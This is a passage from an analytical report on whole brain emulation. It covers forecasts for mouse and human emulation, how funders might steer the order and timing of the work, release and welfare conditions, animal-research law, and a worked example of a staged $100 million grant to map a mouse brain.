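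The whole project would then take five to seven years, depending on how much of the tracing could also overlap with imaging. Beyond that point, better tracing software would make no difference, because everyone would be waiting for the microscopes. Buying more microscopes would shorten the imaging, but technicians would also have to prepare tissue faster.

Tissue preparation is slow for chemical reasons. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one cubic millimetre takes four to five days to embed, expand, stain and image. A human brain has about 1.2 million such blocks, and each needs about an hour and a half of hands-on work, so a whole brain would take roughly 1,000 people a year. Robots could do this work instead, but the gel around the tissue would still take hours to set and swell.

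Experiments on how neurons change are slower still. Researchers can grow human neurons in a dish, stimulate them and examine their molecules, but the cells take one to three months to mature. Each examination destroys the cell, so following a change over time requires many cells. The memo puts the cost at about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for 100 million. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, so this step could be a minor expense or cost more than the human scan.

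AI might replace some of these experiments with detailed simulations of a synapse's molecules. A simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but better algorithms could reduce that cost. AI could alter the forecast most here, because simulation would turn a slow laboratory problem into a computing problem.

AI could also mean fewer failed experiments. The zebrafish team needed hundreds of attempts to record a larva's brain activity and then scan the same brain. A system that predicted which preparations would work could avoid many such attempts. But Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across the whole process, because dozens of steps depend on earlier ones and much of the skill comes from years of practice.

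### From AGI to a human emulation

The memo takes this reasoning to its limit by asking how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. Its answer is about six months at the very best, and plausibly more than a year. AI would do the programming, proofreading and experimental design almost at once, leaving three slow physical steps:

1. Researchers learn the rules by which neurons behave and change.
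2. They scan and emulate at least one mouse, to check that the scan collects the right information and that the rules work.
3. They scan a human brain.

The mouse comes first because the team can scan a human brain only once. The memo estimates that this stage will add at least several months, based on two months for each cycle of building and testing, a figure it calls optimistic.

The six-month figure is a lower limit rather than a forecast. It requires simulations to replace most of the cell experiments, every stage to work the first time, and about $10 billion of equipment. Even then, one batch of cells takes one to three months and one mouse cycle takes two months. A three-month human scan would bring the total to six to eight months, with no time for repairs.

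The supply of microscopes would also be a problem. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 of them, four times as many as a one-year scan. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The memo argues that the instruments are simple enough for industry to build in large numbers, but factories would need time to expand.

Checking whether the emulated person stays the same over time could take longer than any of this, even if the emulation runs at five times human speed. A team that finished in six months would not have had time to do this.

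The memo also measures time from AGI but assumes help from superintelligent AI. If AI took several years to go from matching people to far exceeding them, the emulation would probably come later than the memo suggests. A cautious team might also emulate monkey brains between the mouse and the human, which would take more time.

The memo's scenario is open to these doubts, but it gives much earlier dates than Schons's forecast. If AGI arrived in five to ten years, as the memo expects, and an emulation took one more year, a human emulation could be possible between about 2032 and 2037, though someone would still have to be willing to pay for it. The first mouse emulation would come only months before the first human one, instead of more than a decade before it as in Schons's optimistic forecast. That would leave very little time to learn from emulated animals about suffering or drift.

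### Which gaps can be forecast

The time between today's maps and a mouse connectome is the easiest to forecast. Once a project has money, imaging time is roughly the brain's volume divided by the combined speed of the microscopes. The date therefore depends more on when a project is funded than on any scientific discovery. Schons reports that the people behind E11's barcoding think $150 million and three years might produce several mouse connectomes, while his own budget suggests several would cost $300–500 million. If a fully funded project began by 2028, it would be reasonable to expect a whole mouse connectome in the first half of the 2030s, give or take a few years.

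A minimal emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish is also fairly predictable, because the maps exist and ordinary computers can run the models. The early 2030s is a sensible estimate. A fish emulation is unlikely much sooner because the main zebrafish data set is under a publication embargo. It is much harder to forecast when an emulated fly or fish will learn as the living animal does, since even Schons declines to guess what the work on plasticity would cost.

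Nobody can predict the date of a mouse emulation to within a few years, because it depends on whether what neurons do can be inferred from their structure, and the study that could answer this has not begun. The gap between mouse and human emulations is the least predictable. It could last months if AGI comes first, or half a century if Schons's conservative estimates are right.

Certain results would narrow these ranges:

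| Gap | Sign that it is closing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From a small brain's map to its emulation | A model predicts the effects of stimulation across most of the brain, and fails when its wiring is shuffled | Achieved only for neurons in the worm's head |
| From fly map to mouse map | Researchers proofread 10 mm³ of mouse brain for less than about $14 per neuron | Largest mapped sample is 1 mm³, with proofreading at about $1,000 per neuron |
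| From mouse map to mouse emulation | A model predicts activity from anatomy in animals and brain regions it was not trained on | Synapse size predicts strength in one region |
| From mouse to human | Rules learned in mice correctly predict recordings from human tissue | No complete set of rules to test |

The US National Institutes of Health has a timetable for the second of these gaps. According to Schons, it aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. If the 2028 scan is badly delayed, forecasts for a map of the whole mouse brain should move later too.

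Wider access to equipment is a weaker but useful sign. Davi Bock's laboratory used fast imaging to take 21 million images for the fly connectome, and The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports on his plan to bring the same imaging to other areas of biology. More laboratories with such microscopes would make mapping cheaper but do little to reveal how neurons learn.

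Some announcements will look like progress toward the human milestone without bringing it closer. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Even if the model predicts those data well, it will not be an emulation as long as no one can map the wiring of a whole human brain.

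## Whether the order and timing can be steered

Most dates in these forecasts depend on which projects get money, so funders may be able to change them. Differential technology development means trying to make safer or protective technologies arrive before more dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002, in a paper on threats to humanity's survival. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, applied the idea to emulation at a 2023 workshop that Sandberg chaired. Participants discussed whether a faster programme could produce "aligned software intelligence" in time to reduce the danger from unaligned AGI. People who fear partial emulations use the same reasoning to argue for slowing emulation research.

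### When steering can work

Three conditions have to hold. Someone must control a decision that affects the timing, they must be able to predict whether the change will do good, and other people must not simply fill the gap. Let v be the size of the effect if nobody else reacts, p the probability that the effect is good rather than equally bad, and r the probability that others would do the same work anyway. The expected value of the decision is

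(1 − r) × (2p − 1) × v.

If a funder is 60% sure that a project would help, and there is a 50% chance that someone else would pay for it, the expected value of funding it is only 10% of v.

How high p can be is in dispute. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the post's author argues that grantmakers have funded AI safety research that did more harm than good because they couldn't tell the difference. The author compares them to a used-car buyer who should shop elsewhere because they can't recognise a good car, even though the lot probably has one. A commenter, apparently Byrnes, replies that past failures justify scepticism but funders still have to judge each argument. The commenter adds that researchers' own descriptions are a poor guide, since almost everyone the commenter can think of who does the most dangerous kind of AI research presents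 it as good for safety.

### How much time a billion dollars buys

The field's small size suggests that funders have a lot of control over it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and fewer than 5,000 if overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. They think a single person joining or leaving can profoundly affect the field's direction. A billion dollars would pay 500 people $200,000 a year each for ten years.

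*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times that, which looks like a decade or more of progress. The memo's author expects much less, for three reasons:

- Hiring, training and building laboratories take years, so the money would have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.
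- The most valuable thing to fund is research on how neurons change, but almost nobody works on it, and it may need AI that is itself close to AGI.
- A finished mouse connectome helps only if the scan captured the right molecules, and nobody can check that without knowing the rules by which neurons work.

The memo also estimates how much early spending would shorten the wait between AGI and the first human emulation:

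| AGI arrives in | Other emulation spending before then | Time saved by the whole field | Share due to an extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 0.1 months |

Investment would save little time because AGI could redo most of the earlier work quickly. The time saved per dollar also falls as the investment grows. By the memo's figures, $100 million saves about nine days and $1 billion saves about 15.

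The whole table depends on the third column, for which nobody has data. The table also covers only human emulation after AGI. Funding has a more direct effect on when someone maps a mouse brain or emulates a fly brain, because those projects could finish before AGI.

The Carboncopies Foundation takes the opposite view and treats emulation as a hedge. It argues that if companies still haven't built AGI when a single computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion, they won't be able to keep scaling up at the same rate, and an emulation field that has received steady funding will then be valuable. This is a good reason to keep funding the field, but the hedge loses value as long as AI keeps improving quickly.

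Large private funders have recently changed the balance. Astera (2025), a research institute, committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. Two months later, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) announced over $1 billion in the coming decade for AGI research that borrows from the brain. SiliconANGLE reports that Alphabet's investment arm GV and the venture firm Lux Capital joined Bezos in backing Flourish with $500 million.

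Astera's AGI programme and Flourish alone have more than $1.5 billion to look for AI designs in the brain. Astera's share averages at least $100 million a year, several times the memo's estimate of global spending on emulation. A philanthropist can therefore strongly influence which animal researchers map next, but can do very little to stop the search for the brain's learning algorithms.

### Choosing the animal, the region and the question

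Mapping a brain costs too much for an ordinary research grant, so a few large funders largely decide which animal comes next. According to The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, the map of the adult fly brain depended on three funders happening to support it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus imaged the brain, the US intelligence research agency IARPA paid for mapping tools, and the NIH paid for data analysis. Any of the three could probably have delayed the map by declining.

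The same case shows how hard it is to direct funding to one kind of brain. IARPA developed the tools through MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme that studied mouse cortex to improve machine learning. Those tools then helped to map an insect's brain. Funding for insect brain mapping could just as easily speed up a map of the cortex.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying worms, fish and flies in detail while developing cheaper mapping and better inference methods for mammals. The small-animal work is the safer investment because it carries little AI risk and would show whether a mammal project is likely to succeed. The argument for starting the mammal work at the same time is that it takes years, so waiting until the small-animal work is finished would delay everything that follows.

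Byrnes's distinction between learning regions and innate drives is a reason to map a mammal's hypothalamus and brainstem before its cortex. A funder can require that order in a grant. But a microscope that can map one region can map the others, so the order holds only until another laboratory adopts the method. The Transmitter describes a $19 million effort to give more laboratories access to fast imaging, which would shorten that time.

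A subtler option is to map wiring while holding back work on learning rules. Researchers and their funders can do this through the experiments they choose. They could then study circuits, and emulate an animal with fixed connections, without producing what AI companies most want. But the two kinds of work can't be fully separated, since a wiring map helped to reveal how one circuit in the elephantnose fish learns. The larger objection is that the memo ranks learning rules as the most valuable thing to fund. Anyone who holds back that work gives up on a human emulation that can think for more than a short time, while Astera and Flourish continue theirs.

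Some incentives already maintain the separation. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), a joint programme offers $100,000 to the first team that can read a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses, and gave $25,000 each to four promising papers in November 2025. A team can win the prize by finding out what an animal learned without explaining how the animal learned it, though a winning method might offer clues.

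The foundation also thinks the main shortage is now ways to check models rather than data. Its Brain Emulation Challenge will use software to grow artificial circuits with a hidden function, then produce simulated scans and recordings of them. Teams will compete to rebuild each circuit from those data. Because the organisers know the right answer, they can see exactly where a method fails. A method that works on an artificial circuit may still fail on a real brain, but this work will help whichever animal is emulated first and gives AI developers little they could use. It is probably the best thing a small funder could support.

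### Release rules and conditions on each new animal

Laboratories decide what to publish, and funders can make openness or restriction a condition of a grant. Openness is the norm. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Open Tools*, for example, promises open access to the institute's data and tools. In such a small field, openness lets outsiders help with proofreading and run the controls that a model's makers left out. But nobody can recall a file once others have copied it, which is the argument for restriction, and the case for openness is weaker if computers are insecure.

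The zebrafish team chose a middle course, making its data open but banning the submission of papers until December 2027. Such a ban works because scientists depend on journals and reputation, but it would not stop a company that never planned to publish.

A file's capabilities are a better basis for deciding whether to release it than the animal it came from. Publishing wiring maps of worms, fish and flies does much good and little harm. Of the work described so far, a laboratory would have strong reasons to withhold only a working model of mammalian cortex that learns.

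Funders could also require welfare and security measures before a team moves on to the next animal. For a mouse, these might include Sandberg's laboratory precautions, a limit on the number of copies and their running time, and secure storage for any model that learns. These conditions are easier to introduce while only a few groups could build such a model than after an industry has formed.

No one in the field seems to have written rules for the treatment of emulated animals yet. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics out of their report. The Carboncopies Foundation is drafting an ethics framework, partly because it saw AI companies consider ethics only after releasing their products. It lists researchers' responsibilities, patients' access and consent, and the effects on society as topics, but not the treatment of emulated animals.

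Conditions that applied only to models proved accurate could backfire, because a team could avoid them by never testing its model. It would be better to base them on the animal, the number of neurons and whether the model learns, which anyone can check in advance. Even then, a privately funded company could ignore the conditions unless they became law.

### Going straight to humans

A project could also skip animals. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, outlined a way to do this and said that it might produce human emulations before 2040 if funding were unlimited. The attraction was that alignment researchers could run as software, faster than they can think now. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue on LessWrong, Davidad discussed the plan with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the organiser. The method has four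 main steps:

1. Grow organoids, small clusters of human neurons, thin enough for a microscope to film every cell while it is alive.
2. Slice and scan the same organoids, measuring the proteins in the cell membranes as well as the wiring.
3. Train software to predict the filmed activity from the scan.
4. Scan a whole human brain in the same way and run the resulting model.

Davidad argues that people react too quickly for chemicals to travel far between neurons, so fast thinking must depend on synapses and electrical signals. Both depend on membrane proteins. Davidad was about 70% confident that measuring these proteins would be a serious obstacle, and about 30% confident that non-neuronal cells would be one.

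The microscopes needed to image a human brain and spinal cord in ten years would cost about $120 billion. The tissue occupies about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and expanding it 11-fold in each direction increases this to 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope imaging 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each.

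X-ray imaging could reduce the cost to about $3 billion for 300 beamlines, if researchers made the imaging ten times faster. But X-rays can't distinguish many proteins, so this approach works only if a neuron's shape reveals which proteins it has. To find out, researchers would first have to measure the proteins in samples from every brain area.

Knowing whether an emulation is right may now be a harder problem than paying for it. The memo estimates that fast optics combined with better tissue preparation would lower the price to about $4 billion, although nobody has made that combination work. One participant, apparently Sandberg, thought the most likely failure was that researchers would never connect living tissue, scans and simulations well enough to learn from their mistakes. They might keep adjusting parameters until a wrong model fitted the data.

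Davidad proposed using organoids to solve this problem. They contain human neurons, so a rule learned from them would not have to carry over from mice to humans, and a laboratory could test many organoids quickly. But even if a model matched an organoid's electrical activity perfectly, there would be no behaviour or memory to check. With a worm, researchers could at least test whether the emulation remembers where the worm learned to find food. Thiergart added that whole brains may contain important processes that small pieces lack.

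A commenter would finish emulating the worm first, because some of its learning takes place in the chemistry inside individual neurons rather than in the connections between them. A method that recorded only membranes and synapses would miss this. Davidad partly agrees. When asked how to begin spending $1 billion, Davidad listed finishing the worm alongside protein labelling, organoids and an X-ray beamline.

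The plan's most serious limitation, which Davidad concedes, is that emulations from any process known at the time would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Another commenter doubted that such an emulation, even one of a brilliant physicist, could do original research. Davidad was unsure whether useful work could be broken into pieces short enough for emulations that forget, but did not think the plan would save the world even if the emulations could learn. That is partly why Davidad no longer pursues it.

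The plan would also be hard to run as a closed project that kept its partial results from AI companies. Its 600,000 microscopes, at one per square metre, would fill a building about 780 metres on each side. Participants imagined spreading them over 10 to 100 sites and employing about 100,000 technicians. Even the memo's cheaper version needs 16,000 microscopes and more than a thousand staff.

Skipping animals would therefore leave the first human scan without any test of learning, memory or behaviour, and the subject would not survive it. A commenter suggested that people about to die anyway might volunteer. That would make subjects easier to find but would not make the method more likely to work.

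### Stopping at insects

The opposite choice is to emulate flies and go no further. This would avoid emulating the cortex, the main source of AI risk, and the animals whose suffering is hardest to doubt. But researchers couldn't learn from flies whether the size of a mammal's synapse predicts its strength in every region, how cortex changes with experience, or whether rules that work in one mammal work in another. Emulated flies also couldn't replace most of the mice used in drug research.

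Nobody has the power to enforce such a stop. A company that wants the cortex's learning rule doesn't need to emulate a whole animal, so those who obeyed would mostly be groups that aren't after that rule. A reader of the post about partial emulations instead suggests progressing from flies to mice and then small primates, because ordinary people can check each step by comparing the emulation with the animal, which is much harder with a new kind of AI.

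A pause is more realistic than a permanent stop. Funders could hold back the largest mammal grants until a fly or fish model accurately predicts the effects of stimulation across most of the brain, and its predictions fail when its wiring is shuffled. The larval zebrafish is the better animal to pause at because a model of its brain would also include a vertebrate hypothalamus and brainstem.

### What the law covers

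Animal-research law in the EU, the UK and the US protects living animals, so it does not reach simulated ones:

| Jurisdiction | Main rule | Living animals covered | Emulated animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Directive 2010/63/EU | Vertebrates, including larvae that feed themselves, and cephalopods such as octopuses | No |
| UK | Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Much the same | No |
| US | Animal Welfare Act | Some warm-blooded animals, but not mice and rats bred for research | No |
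| US | Public Health Service policy | Vertebrates in research that its agencies, such as the NIH, fund | No |

None of these rules covers living flies or worms. European law protects fish larvae once they feed themselves, which zebrafish start to do at about five days old. It would therefore protect a living fish of the age used for the connectome, but not an emulation of it. British ministers can extend their act to more invertebrates by order, but Parliament would have to pass a new law to include software.

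The law still affects how teams build an emulation. In Europe, recording from a living mouse requires official approval, and reviewers weigh the harm to the animal against the expected benefit. In the US, a company that uses only private money to record from laboratory mice and scan their brains falls under neither federal rule on animal research.

The rules also push research towards emulation. European law requires scientists to use a method without live animals wherever a satisfactory one exists, and since 2022 US drug law has accepted computer-based tests as possible alternatives to animal studies. An accurate emulated mouse would count as such a method. If it could suffer, the law would have encouraged researchers to shift suffering from animals to emulations, which no rule protects.

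AI law does not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act protects people from AI systems but does not protect the systems, and it exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

### A decision for a funder

Suppose a team asks a foundation for $100 million to map a whole mouse brain in five years, in line with Schons's estimate. The team would start in 2027, finish in 2032 and publish the map.

The foundation should first ask what would happen without its grant. The NIH hopes to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033, so assume that its map would follow in 2036. Assume also a 50% chance that another private funder would back the same team in 2029, which would produce the map in 2034. The grant would then bring the map forward by two or four years, an average of three.

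The memo estimates a 10% chance that human emulations would be useful for AI safety and a 10% chance that the world would agree to halt AGI development long enough to build them. If both were true, having emulations in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by ten percentage points. Spending $100 million would raise the chance of having them in time by about 0.3%. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of 3 in a million.

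On the other side, the same $100 million would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days. If ten more years of preparation would reduce the risk of catastrophe by y percentage points, spread evenly, losing 0.8 days costs

y × 0.8 / 3,650 percentage points.

This equals the benefit when y is about 1.4. The grant is slightly harmful if ten more years would help by more than that, and slightly good if they would help by less. Either way the effect is tiny, and every input is a guess. A mouse map would also probably help human emulation less than the average project in the memo's estimate, because mouse scanning is not what would delay human emulation after AGI.

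The balance changes if the team adds experiments on how cortex learns. Even a 0.1% chance of saving AI developers five years is an expected saving of 1.8 days, more than twice the figure for the original project. The foundation should therefore leave those experiments out of the grant.

Making the map would do little harm to animal welfare. It would kill some mice, but the wiring diagram can't feel anything. If someone later ran a model based on the published map, the foundation could not enforce any conditions on its use. Such a model would probably be too crude to be sentient, because its connections would be fixed and its parameters guessed, but this would become less certain as methods improved.

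The case for the grant therefore depends mostly on its value to neuroscience and medicine, and on whether the map would be good enough to use. A $100 million budget allows $1.43 for each of 70 million neurons. Proofreading a rodent neuron now costs about $1,000, and even PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain would only reduce that to about $12. The finished map might also lack the molecular information a model needs.

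Both problems are cheaper to discover early, so the foundation should offer the money in stages:

| Stage | Budget | Reason to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Record from slices of hypothalamus and brainstem, then scan and trace the same tissue | $10 million | Structure and proteins predict the recordings, and the total cost is heading below $1.43 per neuron |
| Image one whole brain with the same labels | $40 million | The tissue survives without large gaps or distortions |
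| Trace the whole brain, starting with the hypothalamus and brainstem | $50 million | The first regions meet the agreed accuracy |

The split between stages is illustrative, but the order matters because it puts the regions most useful for alignment first and tests the molecular labels before the team uses up a whole brain.

On present evidence, the foundation should approve only the first stage. A $10 million grant also does better in the memo's figures, with half the benefit of a $100 million grant at a tenth of the cost. If it also brings AGI forward by a tenth as much, the grant breaks even when y, the percentage-point reduction in risk from ten more years, is about 7. A foundation that expects a larger reduction should decline even the pilot and fund validation instead, unless the pilot's scientific value outweighs the risk.
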